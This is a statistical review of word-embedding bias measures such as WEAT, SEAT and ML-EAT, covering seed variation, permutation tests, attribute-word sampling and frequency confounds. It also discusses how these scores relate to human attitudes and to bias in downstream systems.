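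Whitening could help test whether the scores vary because the vectors are stretched differently or because the models learned different things about the words. If one run's vectors were a stretched and rotated copy of another's, whitening both with the same sample of words and sentences would leave only a rotation, so their cosines and values of d would be identical. An analyst could calculate SEAT scores for the 25 MultiBERTs before and after whitening. A much smaller spread afterwards would support the stretching explanation. If the spread stayed the same, the models would probably differ in what they had learned. The results on pronouns and professions make some difference in learning likely, because a harmless change of scale can't alter a model's predictions.

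### What ten models can establish

One positive and one negative score are enough to prove that a score can change sign with the seed, but ten models are too few to show how often this happens. Five of the ten are BERT-base and five are BERT-large, so most conclusions about either size are based on five runs.

The next table shows what conclusions different numbers of runs can support. If d had the same sign in every run, the second column gives the largest proportion of future runs that could have the opposite sign, at 95% confidence. The other columns apply if d is normally distributed across runs.

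| Runs | Possible share of opposite signs | True standard deviation, relative to the estimate | Smallest significant difference between two groups of this size, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | up to 45% | 0.60 to 2.87 times | 1.5 |
| 10 | up to 26% | 0.69 to 1.83 times | 0.9 |
| 25 | up to 11% | 0.78 to 1.39 times | 0.6 |

Five runs that all give a positive score are weak evidence that the next run will too. If the standard deviation of the five scores is 0.2, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.57. Comparing five base models with five large ones can't show whether size affects the average score unless the two averages differ by at least about 1.5 times the standard deviation between seeds.

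As with static vectors, retraining with new seeds does not capture the uncertainty that comes from the choice of training text. The evidence also comes from models that are fairly small by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, but the checkpoints from those runs were not public when they wrote.

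## What the significance test can and cannot show

Whether a test result is significant can depend on the training run. In *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023), George, Chew and Needell trained GloVe ten times on the same web text and ran the 2017 mathematics and arts test on each set of vectors. The p-value ranged from 0.016 to 0.144, with a median of 0.041, and the effect size d ranged from 0.57 to 1.08.

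Those p-values are all correct. The permutation test reshuffles only the target words, so its null hypothesis is that the target words are interchangeable given these attribute words, this model and these sentences. A low p-value is evidence that the words in X and Y differ in their association scores, but it doesn't show what would happen with other attribute words, other sentences or another training run.

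### How much d varies under reshuffling

Reshuffling changes which list a word belongs to but not its association score. The denominator of d is the standard deviation of all the target words' scores, so it stays the same in every split, and only the difference between the two means changes.

With n words a side, let v be the sample variance of all 2n scores. The mean of n scores drawn from the 2n without replacement has a variance of v/(2n). If the new X list's mean is above the overall mean, the new Y list's mean is below it by the same amount, so the gap is twice the deviation and has a variance of 4 × v/(2n), or 2v/n. Dividing by v and taking the square root gives

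standard deviation of d under reshuffling = √(2/n)

This is exact for the sample version of d, whatever the scores are. For eight words, the population version gives 0.52 instead of 0.50. The thresholds in the next table are approximate because they depend on how the scores are distributed.

| Target words per side | Standard deviation of d | d needed for p = 0.05 | d needed for p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
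| 6 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

An effect size (d) of 0.8 is large by the usual thresholds, but with eight words in each target set, about one in nine random reshuffles of the words between the two sets gives a value at least that far from zero.

With this rule, readers can also work out the p-value fairly accurately from d and the number of target words, so p and d aren't separate pieces of evidence. The mathematics and arts test from 2017 has a d of 1.06, which is 2.1 standard deviations above zero. A normal curve has 0.017 of its area beyond that point, and Caliskan and colleagues reported a p of 0.018.

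### Chance differences between attribute words

The test holds the attribute words fixed, so if the male and female words differ by accident in how close they are to mathematics, the difference counts as bias. To see how large this effect can be, take one attribute word a and calculate the gap between its average cosines with the two target lists:

g(a) = mean of cos(x, a) over X − mean of cos(y, a) over Y

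The numerator of d is the mean of g over A minus the mean of g over B. (It uses the same cosines as before, averaged in a different order.) Now treat the attribute words as a sample from all the words that could have represented each concept, and let τ be the standard deviation of g among such words. With m words on each list, each mean has a variance of τ²/m, and the difference between them has

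extra variance = 2τ²/m

Adding target words doesn't reduce τ. With short target lists, g(a) also contains noise from individual pairs of words, but longer lists average this noise out.

The value of τ is likely to be well above zero because mathematics words and arts words appear in different kinds of text, so most words are probably somewhat closer to one list than to the other. For example, if "aunt" is common in novels and reviewers of novels also write about poetry, "aunt" will be closer to the arts words whatever the text implies about women.

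The following table shows how often the test would give a significant result (one-sided p below 0.05) when the two attribute concepts don't differ in general. The rates are for τ equal to the standard deviation of association scores within a target list, which is an arbitrary choice.

| Target words per list | Attribute words per list | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 | 8% |
| 8 | 8 | 12% |
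| 25 | 25 | 12% |
| 25 | 8 | 21% |
| 100 | 8 | 33% |

Longer target lists reduce the variation that the test measures but not the variation from the attribute words. This makes the test more sensitive to accidents in the choice of eight attribute words.

The psychologist Herbert Clark described the same mistake in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers showed a few dozen words to participants, tested whether the result would hold for other participants, and then drew conclusions about language in general. Their statistics treated the participants as a sample but the words as if no others existed. Clark proposed treating both as samples. In a WEAT, the target words take the place of the participants, and the statistics treat the attribute words as fixed.

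Treating the test words as fixed is reasonable if the claim concerns only those words, or if they nearly exhaust the category. English has only a few pronouns and everyday nouns for men and women, so a list of eight covers much of what an analyst might have chosen. But English has thousands of pleasant words, so a list of 25 leaves out almost all of them.

Analysts can check the attribute words by reshuffling them between lists A and B while keeping the target lists, X and Y, fixed. The numerator is the same as in the ordinary test, which reshuffles the target words. A result that is significant only in the ordinary test may depend on a few attribute words. Significance in both tests is better evidence, although neither p-value accounts for variation in both the target and attribute words.

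In *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*, Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024) measured how much d varies when the attribute words are redrawn. For each of the ten 2017 tests, they pooled attribute lists A and B, then drew two new lists of two words each and calculated d 100 times. Their score, SD-WEAT, is the standard deviation of those 100 values. It correlated with the original d at 0.79 across the ten tests, but it has no sign, so it can't show which group is closer to which attribute.

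They also drew 10,000 pairs of attribute lists at random from the GloVe vocabulary. These show how much d varies with words unrelated to the question, which is useful for any WEAT. The significance test based on these lists is less convincing. They divided the lists into 100 groups of 100, calculated the standard deviation of d in each group, and used the spread of those 100 values to judge whether a result was significant. That spread is mostly simulation noise. With 1,000 draws per group, it would be about a third as large, and the same SD-WEAT score would look far more significant. Pooled CEAT scores have a similar weakness.

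### Sentences that share a word

SEAT complicates the test further by treating every sentence as a separate target. In the earlier example of eight names in six templates, a d of 0.48 was just significant at 0.01. That threshold assumes 48 independent sentences per side, but sentences that share a name, such as "This is Katie" and "Katie is here", aren't independent evidence about women's names.

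If all six sentences for a name had the same score, the test would effectively have eight targets on each side, and about 17% of reshuffles would produce a d of at least 0.48. If the scores of two sentences with the same name correlated at 0.5, about 11% would. Reshuffling whole names, with each name's sentences kept together, would fix this and take no more computing.

The choice of sentence can also reverse a significant result. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) tested CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. The targets were pictures of White and Black people, and the attributes were the pleasant and unpleasant words from 2017. When each word was entered alone, d was 1.05, with the pictures of White people closer to the pleasant words. When the words were placed in the prompt "a picture that brings to mind [word]", d was −1.20. Both scores were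 significant, and both p-values can be correct because each applies only to the wording tested.

### Does averaging create false confidence?

In *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024) conclude that significance tests on "pre-averaged" data exaggerate the evidence for bias. WEAT uses such data because it averages each target word's cosines before it compares the lists. These averages vary less than the cosines behind them and don't show how many cosines there were.

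They support this with a simulation in which no bias exists. Each of the four lists has eight words, and all 256 cosines come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.08. They deliberately picked an unusual sample, with an S of 0.39 and a d of 1.27, for which reshuffling gave a two-sided p of 0.0086. Then they generated 10,000 new samples and reported that about 38% had a d at least as extreme.

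That figure can't be right, because a d of 1.27 is 2.5 standard deviations from zero, and only about 1% of samples should be that extreme. If it were right, the permutation test would be useless, since a result with a p-value of 0.01 would occur more than a third of the time.

The paper's own figures support the same conclusion. In this simulation, an association score has a standard deviation of 0.08 × √(1/8 + 1/8), or 0.04, so the standard deviation of S is 0.04 × √16, or 0.16. An S of 0.39 is 2.4 standard deviations from zero, and the paper reports p = 0.01 for it. But d is S/8 divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which was 0.038 in this sample, almost exactly its expected value, so the same result can't be a one-in-three event by d if it is a one-in-a-hundred event by S.

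The axis in the plot of simulated effect sizes runs to 5, although d can't exceed 2. The code probably divided by the wrong standard deviation. The 38% figure appears in both the published article and the preprint, *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023).

When the target words are interchangeable, every split is equally likely, so the permutation test gives a p of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of samples. Searching for one such sample and finding it doesn't show that the test gives low p-values too often.

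Averaging doesn't lose information in this simulation either. The standard error of the gap between the lists is 0.02 whether we calculate it from the 256 raw cosines, as 0.08 × √(4/64), or from the 16 association scores, as 0.04 × √(2/8).

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also ran t-tests on the raw cosines in their chosen sample. The X and Y words differed significantly in their distance from the A words (p = 0.02) but not from the B words (p = 0.22), and they take this as a sign that the evidence for bias was weak. But each t-test covers only half of the comparison. Combining the two differences using the published confidence intervals gives a p of about 0.01, close to the result of the permutation test.

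Part of the criticism is still correct, because d divides by the spread of averages and so depends on how many cosines went into each average. If the gap between the target lists is 0.04 and each cosine has random variation of 0.08, then for long target lists d would be about 0.49 with two attribute words per list, 0.89 with eight and 1.32 with 25. The underlying association is the same each time, so the usual thresholds for small, medium and large effects mean little unless the attribute lists are similar in length.

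The simulation also omits the main reason the test can be overconfident. It draws every cosine independently, so τ is zero. In a real model, all the cosines for "she" use the same vector, so an unusual vector affects all of them.

### A Bayesian model with control words

As an alternative to a single score, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak model the individual distances. The distance between two words is 1 minus their cosine, so unrelated words are about 1 apart. The model compares words for social groups, such as "she" or "imam", with attribute words from four categories:

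- words from the stereotype of that group
- words from the stereotype of another group
- words related to people but not to the stereotype, such as "breakfast" and "visitor"
- neutral words, such as "ballpark" and "clock"

Each group word has its own average distance to each category. The model assumes that these averages vary around an overall average for the category:

distance ~ Normal(average for this word and category, σ)

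average for this word and category ~ Normal(overall average for the category, spread for the category)

A layered model like this is called hierarchical. It starts with a normal distribution for each overall average, centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Fitting the model to the data updates these distributions and gives a range of plausible values for every average. The paper reports 89% intervals, the narrowest ranges that contain 89% of the probability.

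Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak applied the model to word lists for gender, race and religion and to two of the WEAT tests, using Google News, GloVe and Reddit vectors. They found mostly wide intervals and, in most cases, no strong reason to claim systematic bias. For gender in the Reddit vectors, stereotyped job titles were about 0.6 from the gendered words and control words about 0.9, but a job title's distance hardly depended on whether its stereotype matched the word's gender. Without the control words, an analyst might have mistaken the closeness of all the job titles for evidence of a stereotype.

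Control words also help check attempts to remove bias. Debiasing the Reddit vectors brought the averages for the religious stereotypes closer to those of neutral words, but it also moved the ordinary words related to people. Controls need to be chosen carefully, though. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak chose theirs by intuition, and their neutral list includes "despicable", "damned" and "militias".

The wide intervals aren't good evidence that WEAT's significant results are false alarms. The model has no term for how close a group word is to words in general. If "hers" is far from most words, that widens the intervals for all four categories, whereas WEAT removes this general difference by subtracting one average cosine from another. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also judge differences by whether intervals overlap, a method they call crude. Two independent, equally uncertain averages can have 89% intervals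 that just touch even though the difference between the averages has a p-value of about 0.02.

The intervals may be too narrow because the model has no term for individual attribute words. It treats the distances from "nurse" to 14 gendered words as 14 separate observations about stereotypes. WEAT has the same problem, but adding a term for each attribute word would fix it here without changing the rest of the design.

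### Testing many lists

Ten independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. All ten GloVe results from 2017 remain significant under this correction, even with the published p-values rounded up, so multiple testing doesn't explain them.

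Unreported attempts are a bigger problem, because readers can't correct for tests they don't know about. An analyst could try several lists of female words, singular and plural forms, a few templates and two or three models, and then report only the clearest result. In 20 independent attempts with eight words in each target set and no real association, the highest d would be about 0.9 on average. Real attempts overlap, so the highest value would usually be lower, but still too high. Choosing the lists before seeing any scores prevents this.

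If the analyst tries several attribute lists on the same target words, the permutation test can allow for it. In each reshuffle, the program calculates d with every attribute list and keeps the highest value. Comparing the real scores with these maxima accounts for both the number of lists and their overlap.

### Non-significant scores

The test often misses real differences when the lists are short. The next table gives the approximate chance of a significant result (one-sided p below 0.05) when the true gap between the lists is either half the spread within them or equal to that spread.

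| Target words per side | Gap is half the spread | Gap equals the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24% | 60% |
| 25 | 54% | 97% |

With eight words on each side, a test would miss the smaller difference three times out of four, so a non-significant result is only weak evidence that there is no bias.

To show that an association is small, the analyst must define "small" in advance and then show that larger values are implausible. If the limit is an effect size (d) of 0.3 in either direction, this takes at least 60 words in each target set, even if the measured d is zero. Few published lists are that long, and the calculation treats the attribute words as fixed.

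George and colleagues use the p-value differently, as a measure of how well the association scores separate X from Y. They read 0 as perfect separation, 0.5 as none and 1 as perfect separation in the opposite direction. But p also depends on the length of the lists. A d of 0.5 gives a p of about 0.16 with eight words in each list and 0.04 with 25, although the separation is the same.

The p-value also stops changing once the two sets of words are completely separated. When George and colleagues swapped gendered words in the training text, the median d on the career and family test fell from 1.77 to 1.60, but the median p stayed at 0.000078, the lowest value possible with eight words in each set.

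### Comparing d between models

Suppose d is 0.9 in one model and 0.7 in another, with eight words in each target set. Only the first score is significant at 0.05, but to claim that the models differ, the analyst has to test the difference between the two scores.

Both models use the same target words, which makes the comparison more precise. In each model, divide every word's association score by the standard deviation of all the scores. Subtract the second model's result from the first's, word by word, and reshuffle these differences between X and Y. If the two models' scores correlate at ρ, the difference in d has a standard deviation under reshuffling of

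√(2(1 − ρ)) × √(2/n)

With eight words on each side, the standard error of the difference between the two models' values of d is 0.22 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.50 when ρ is 0.5. The values would have to differ by about 0.44 in the first case and 0.98 in the second to be significant at the usual two-sided level of 0.05. A difference of 0.2 would not be significant even when the models agree closely.

This test still compares one training run with another. George and colleagues improved on this by training ten sets of vectors with their own debiasing method, which adjusts the co-occurrence counts before training, and ten without it. On the mathematics and arts test, d ranged from 0.57 to 1.08 without the method and from −0.09 to 0.57 with it. The ranges barely overlap, so differences between random seeds are very unlikely to explain the reduction. But all 20 scores use the same eight mathematics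 words and eight arts words, so the experiment can't show how well the method would work on other words.

### Scoring each target list separately

Even a clear difference between X and Y leaves open what each list contributes. ML-EAT, the method that Wolfe and colleagues propose, keeps the ordinary d and adds a score for each target list alone. For list X, it calculates each attribute word's average cosine with the X words:

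u(a) = mean of cos(x, a) over X

d for X alone = (mean of u over A − mean of u over B) / standard deviation of u over A and B

It tests this score by reshuffling the attribute words and also reports the four average cosines that make up the comparison. These are the results for the 2017 tests on GloVe. An asterisk marks a significant score, and all ten scores in the third column are significant too.

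| Test | Attribute words per list | d | X alone | Y alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects; pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.50 | 0.60* | −0.69* |
| Instruments, weapons; pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.53 | 1.15* | −0.59* |
| European American, African American names (1998 list) | 25 | 1.40 | 0.46 | −0.31 |
| The same groups (résumé names) | 25 | 1.49 | 0.35 | −0.39 |
| The same groups (résumé names, shorter attribute lists) | 8 | 1.28 | 1.12* | 0.63 |
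| Male, female names; career, family | 8 | 1.81 | 0.31 | −1.39* |
| Mathematics, arts; male, female | 8 | 1.05 | 0.38 | −0.33 |
| Science, arts; male, female | 8 | 1.23 | 0.83* | −0.05 |
| Mental, physical disease; temporary, permanent | 7 | 1.38 | −0.65 | −1.20* |
| Young, old people's names; pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 1.21 | 1.09* | 0.94* |

X is clearly closer to A and Y clearly closer to B only in the first two tests. In the last test, young and old people's names are both closer to the pleasant words, the young names more so. Mathematics words have an average cosine of 0.10 with male words and 0.09 with female words, and arts words have averages of 0.23 and 0.24. The effect size d can be above 1 even when these averages differ by only about 0.01.

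Wolfe and colleagues sort the tests into patterns according to which of the separate scores are significant, which again depends partly on the length of the word lists. Flowers score 0.60 with 25 attribute words per list, and this counts as an association with pleasantness. African American names score slightly higher, at 0.63, but this counts as no association because their lists have only eight words each, which makes the score less certain.

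The same problem affects their historical example. On vectors trained on books from each decade, d for mathematics and arts fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s. Wolfe and colleagues argue that the underlying pattern did not change, because neither separate score was significant in either period. But with eight words per list, non-significant results in both periods can't show that the pattern stayed the same. The rise in d may also not be real, because if the two scores are independent, they differ by only about 1.7 standard deviations.

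A separate score also tends to be noisier than the contrast between X and Y. Some attribute words are closer than others to almost everything, and comparing X with Y removes much of that variation, while scoring X alone keeps it. So a non-significant separate score doesn't mean that the overall d depends on a few attribute words. Reshuffling the attribute words on the gap g(a) is a better test of that. Running all three ML-EAT tests turns ten significance tests into 30, which increases the need for a correction for multiple testing.

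### Words, sentences and training runs together

An analyst who wants to generalise beyond one set of choices has to treat each choice as a source of variation. Suppose every word appears in the same k templates and the analyst repeats the test on r training runs. Let σ be the spread of association scores within a target list, and let κ and λ be the amounts by which the gap between the lists varies across templates and across runs. If these sources are independent, then

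variance of the gap ≈ 2σ²/n + 2τ²/m + κ²/k + λ²/r

plus a smaller term for noise in individual pairs of words. The ordinary permutation test covers only the first term and the noise. With invented values of 0.03 for σ and τ, 0.02 for κ and 0.01 for λ, the standard error of the gap is:

| Target words per list | Attribute words per list | Templates | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.031 |
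| 8 | 8 | 1 | 25 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 0.023 |
| 25 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 0.019 |
| 25 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 0.014 |

For the design in the top row, the permutation test would use a standard error of about 0.015, half the true value. A gap of 0.04 would look highly significant, at 2.7 standard errors, when it is really only 1.3. Training 24 more models would barely reduce the uncertainty in this example, because most of it comes from the words and templates. Real values of the four spreads could lead to different priorities.

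One mixed-effects model, fitted to the individual cosines, can estimate all four sources of variation. It needs a term for each word's general closeness to other words, so that this closeness doesn't count as association. The model estimates a separate difference between A and B for each target word, a separate difference between X and Y for each attribute word, and a separate gap for each template and training run. The average gap, with an interval that includes all four sources, replaces the p-value. If the attributes are natural pairs, such as "uncle" and "aunt", the model can treat each pair as a unit, which removes the effects of the age or family role that both words share.

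CEAT, the multibootstrap and Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's model each cover part of this. Combining them mostly requires enough words, sentences and training runs. Two or three templates are too few to estimate κ reliably, and nobody can estimate λ for a model whose developer has released only one training run.

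## Comparisons with word frequency, human attitudes and model behaviour

Association scores that are sensitive to their word lists may still carry information about the world, so researchers have compared them with surveys of people's attitudes and with the behaviour of systems that use the vectors. Word frequency complicates both comparisons because it can raise or lower a score without any change in how a text portrays a group.

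### Racial attitudes in 214 metropolitan areas

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, calculated a separate WEAT score for each of 214 US metropolitan areas from 1.12 billion tweets. Most areas had too few tweets to train a good model from nothing. The researchers therefore trained word2vec on about a million tweets from all the areas, then continued training a copy of it on 500,000 tweets from each area. They repeated this five times and averaged the scores.

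They merged the 2017 lists of European American and African American names, and the lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. A higher score means the African American names are closer to the unpleasant words, relative to the European American names.

The next table shows how these scores relate to five measures of racial attitudes and segregation. The first column of figures gives plain correlations. The others give standardised regression coefficients, which measure the association after controlling for other variables. The standard controls include poverty, education and population density. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

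| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Black share of names | Black share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.06 | 0.12* |
| Stated preference for White people | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.10 | 0.16* |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 | −0.12 |

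All five simple correlations are significant, but three have the wrong sign. Areas where White residents expressed more racial resentment had lower anti-Black scores on WEAT.

The size of the Black population could explain both signs. The IAT averages include test takers of every race, and Black test takers show less preference for White people on average. An area with many Black residents would therefore tend to have a lower IAT average even if its White residents were typical. The two survey measures include only White respondents, whose resentment may be higher in such areas.

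van Loon and colleagues argue that population affects the WEAT score through the names. The Black share of the population explains over half the variance in how often the African American names occur relative to the European American ones. People also use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to group words of similar frequency. A name that is rare in an area's tweets may therefore end up near unpleasant words, whatever people write about those who bear it.

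A shared cause like this can create a correlation between two things that have no other link. If x is the score, y the attitude and f the name frequency, and f is the only connection between them, then

correlation of x and y = (correlation of x and f) × (correlation of y and f)

With invented values of −0.6 and −0.4, the result is 0.24, about the size of the correlations in the table. Adding more areas wouldn't remove this false link and would make it more statistically significant.

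When the researchers tested their explanation by adding the Black share of all name occurrences to the regression, none of the five links remained significant. Frequency is a convincing explanation for the IAT result, where the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.06. It is less convincing for segregation, where the coefficient fell only from −0.19 to −0.12, the same drop as with the population control. With 214 areas, the standard error is roughly 0.07, so a value of −0.19 is still consistent with the data. The paper's description of the measured bias as "a complete methodological artifact" is stronger than this evidence supports.

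The control also can't show how frequency changes the score. The study doesn't directly test whether frequent words are closer to pleasant ones. Every area's model started from the same vectors, so a name that rarely occurs in an area's tweets would stay near its starting position, and its score would mostly reflect the national sample. This would also produce a link between frequency and score. A stronger test of whether frequency causes the differences would be to remove tweets until each name is equally common in every area, then retrain the models.

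### Gender scores in shuffled text

Text without any associations provides stronger evidence that frequency alone can change scores. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) trained GloVe and SGNS on English Wikipedia and calculated the association score s of 222,144 words, using the female and male words from 2017. Frequent words leaned male on average with both methods, and rare words leaned female with GloVe.

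Common words still leaned male after researchers randomly shuffled all the words in the Wikipedia corpus, which kept every word's frequency but destroyed its contexts. They were testing whether the lean arose because Wikipedia uses common words more often in connection with men. They shuffled the corpus five times, retrained the models and averaged each word's scores. The male lean was large among words that occurred more than about 10,000 times.

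The lean is real, but averaging over five shuffles can make it look up to 2.2 times as large as in a single shuffled corpus. The paper measures the lean as the average score in a frequency band divided by the standard deviation of the scores in that band, and averaging over shuffles lowers that standard deviation by removing some of the random variation.

The likely source is a difference in word frequency between the attribute lists. The eight male words occur 24.8 million times in the corpus and the eight female words 8.4 million times. "He" alone occurs 11.8 million times, against 3.5 million for "she". This matches the concern behind the 2019 frequency proposition, but here it appears in trained vectors and with lists of eight words.

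Valentini and colleagues compared these scores with the log ratio from the RIPA formula, which they calculated directly from each word's co-occurrence counts with the female and male words. On the shuffled text, the log ratio had a slight male lean that hardly varied with frequency. But it is noisy for rare words and ignores indirect associations, such as those between words that appear with the same neighbours but seldom with each other.

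The experiments measure s rather than d. A shift in s that all the target words share does not change d, but frequency can affect d when one target list contains more common words than the other. Suppose s changes by 0.02 for every tenfold difference in frequency, the X words are ten times as common as the Y words, and the standard deviation of s within each list is 0.03. Frequency alone then produces a d of 0.63, a medium effect by the usual thresholds. An analyst can check for this by training embeddings on shuffled copies of the corpus and calculating d with the same lists.

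### Removing sentences that contain "he"

In a companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues changed the frequency of one attribute word and left the rest of the text mostly intact. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word occurred one million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, down from almost 12 million. The count for "she" hardly changed. Since the deletions were random, they shouldn't systematically change what the remaining sentences imply about men.

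The researchers then scored 4,384 words with "she" as list A and "he" as list B. The effect depended on the training method:

| Method | Effect of making "he" rarer |
|---|---|
| GloVe | Frequent words moved towards "she" and rare words towards "he" |
| SGNS | Frequent words moved towards "she", while the others hardly changed |
| fastText, which also uses parts of words | Words of every frequency moved towards "she" |

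On GloVe, the changes were large enough to reverse individual results. When "he" was rarest, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", while "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". The same experiment with "african" and "european", and with "rich" and "poor", gave similar patterns.

Reducing a word's frequency a thousandfold is an extreme intervention, and changing "he" would have less effect in a list of eight words than in a list of one. But published lists do contain words with very different frequencies. On the 2017 female list, "her" is about 650 times as common in Wikipedia as "hers", and both have the same weight in the average.

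Valentini and colleagues tested 78 combinations of training method and settings on shuffled text, and in every case the cosine between two words depended on their frequencies. They suggest choosing attribute lists with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents before training to balance the frequencies. Both are harder with long lists, and duplicating documents also gives extra weight to everything else in them.

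### The same associations in many corpora and languages

Some associations recur across very different texts. *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* (Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined more than 65 million words of language by and for children and adults, including conversations, books, films and television, and found gender stereotypes in every corpus. The study scored more than 600 personality traits and more than 300 occupations, as well as a few chosen contrasts such as work and home.

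This is good evidence that the stereotypes don't come from just one odd collection of text or a handful of trait words. Long lists of traits and occupations also make it harder to pick words that give the desired result. But the main comparison is between corpora, so it doesn't show how much a score would change if the researchers replaced their male and female words with another reasonable set.

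Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender Stereotypes Are Reflected in the Distributional Structure of 25 Languages*, compared word-embedding scores with IAT results from 656,636 people. Speakers of languages whose embeddings linked men more strongly with careers also tended to show a stronger link on the IAT. The word lists had to be translated, so the study tests whether a result holds when language and words change together, but it can't separate their effects.

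The large number of participants makes each country's average attitude precise, but the comparison between languages still has only 25 cases. With 25 independent cases, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.75. Related languages such as Danish and Swedish aren't fully independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Scores have also followed changes in employment over time. Garg and colleagues found in 2018 that the gender associations of occupations in historical texts correlated with women's share of those jobs. An error that affected every period equally couldn't produce this result.

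Agreement across corpora is weaker evidence against frequency effects, because male pronouns and nouns are usually more common than female ones in large English corpora and the same distortion could recur in each. Calculating d on a shuffled copy of every corpus would test for this distortion. If the stereotypes disappeared in the shuffled copies, frequency couldn't explain them.

### WEAT and the behaviour of trained systems

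Many researchers use WEAT to judge whether a system will treat groups differently. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this use of WEAT with word2vec and fastText vectors. They made some sets of vectors more biased and others less biased, built a system with each set, and compared the set's WEAT score with the system's behaviour.

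One type of system worked out whom a pronoun referred to. Its bias score was the difference between its performance on sentences that fit a stereotype, such as those with a male physician, and on sentences that reversed it. The other type detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, and its bias score was the difference in its performance on tweets about different groups. The researchers measured performance by both precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the system finds).

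They found a moderately high correlation in a few conditions, but no correlation or a negative one in most. They recommend measuring bias in the finished system, which is sensible for anyone checking a particular system. The missing correlation could have several causes, including noise and a poor match between the words in WEAT and the words in the task.

### How noise can hide a correlation

When two measures contain independent random errors, the correlation between them is lower than the correlation between the things they measure:

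observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences, in this case between models. Imperfect reliability makes the observed correlation between two measures weaker than the true correlation, an effect statisticians call attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.50 and 0.70, the observed correlation is 0.60 × √(0.50 × 0.70), or about 0.35.

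A weaker correlation also takes more data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, a study needs about 20 models if the correlation is 0.60 and about 60 if it is 0.35. A small study could easily miss a fairly strong link and report that WEAT doesn't predict behaviour.

The intraclass correlations from the retraining experiments can't go directly into this formula, because they describe differences between gendered pairs or target words within one kind of model, while the formula depends on differences between models. If the models in a study are all equally biased, reliability will be low even when each score is fairly precise, because all the variation between the models' scores is noise.

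Attenuation can't turn a positive correlation negative or explain every weak result. With the reliabilities above, an observed correlation of 0.05 would imply a true correlation of only 0.08. To measure the effect of noise, researchers need to repeat the training of both the embeddings and the system built on them.

### Matching the words on both sides

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the earlier comparisons used mismatched words. WEAT measured links between gender and school subjects, for instance, while the pronoun task depended on links between gender and occupations. They repeated the English experiments with 45 sets of vectors per condition and took new WEAT word lists from the tasks. For the pronoun task, the lists paired the task's stereotypically male and female jobs with "he"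 and "him" against "she" and "her".

| Behaviour | Matched lists, word2vec | Matched lists, fastText | Standard WEAT lists, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias in pronoun resolution | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Gender bias in hate speech detection | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Racial bias in hate speech detection | −0.20 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.09 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

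The ranges cover precision, recall and a score that combines them. For pronouns, the correlation varied from almost none to very strong depending on the word lists. By the attenuation formula, an observed correlation of 0.9 requires both measures to have a reliability of at least 0.81, so WEAT can evidently be reliable when the models differ a lot in the association it measures.

But the matched and standard conditions differed in the lists used to alter the vectors, as well as the lists in the test. Katô and Miyao created more and less biased vectors by moving words closer together or further apart, or by removing some sentences before training. They chose what to change using lists of occupations in the matched condition and lists based on careers, family, mathematics, science and the arts in the standard condition.

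The high correlation therefore shows that WEAT scores and the pronoun system's results both change when researchers deliberately alter the links between gender and jobs, but not that matched lists would predict differences between unaltered vectors. In the standard condition, the alterations may hardly have affected the jobs in the pronoun task, in which case WEAT was being correlated mostly with noise. Scoring the same sets of vectors with both kinds of list would separate the effect of the choice of test words from the effect of the choice of words to alter.

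The hate speech results are weak but perhaps still informative. Katô and Miyao expected racial bias to raise the difference in precision and lower the difference in recall, and the reverse for gender. With matched lists, all eight correlations have the expected sign, although most are small and only one is significant at the 0.05 level. Precision and recall tend to trade off, so the eight correlations aren't independent. Whether a tweet is hateful also depends on how its words combine, which a comparison of single words can't capture.

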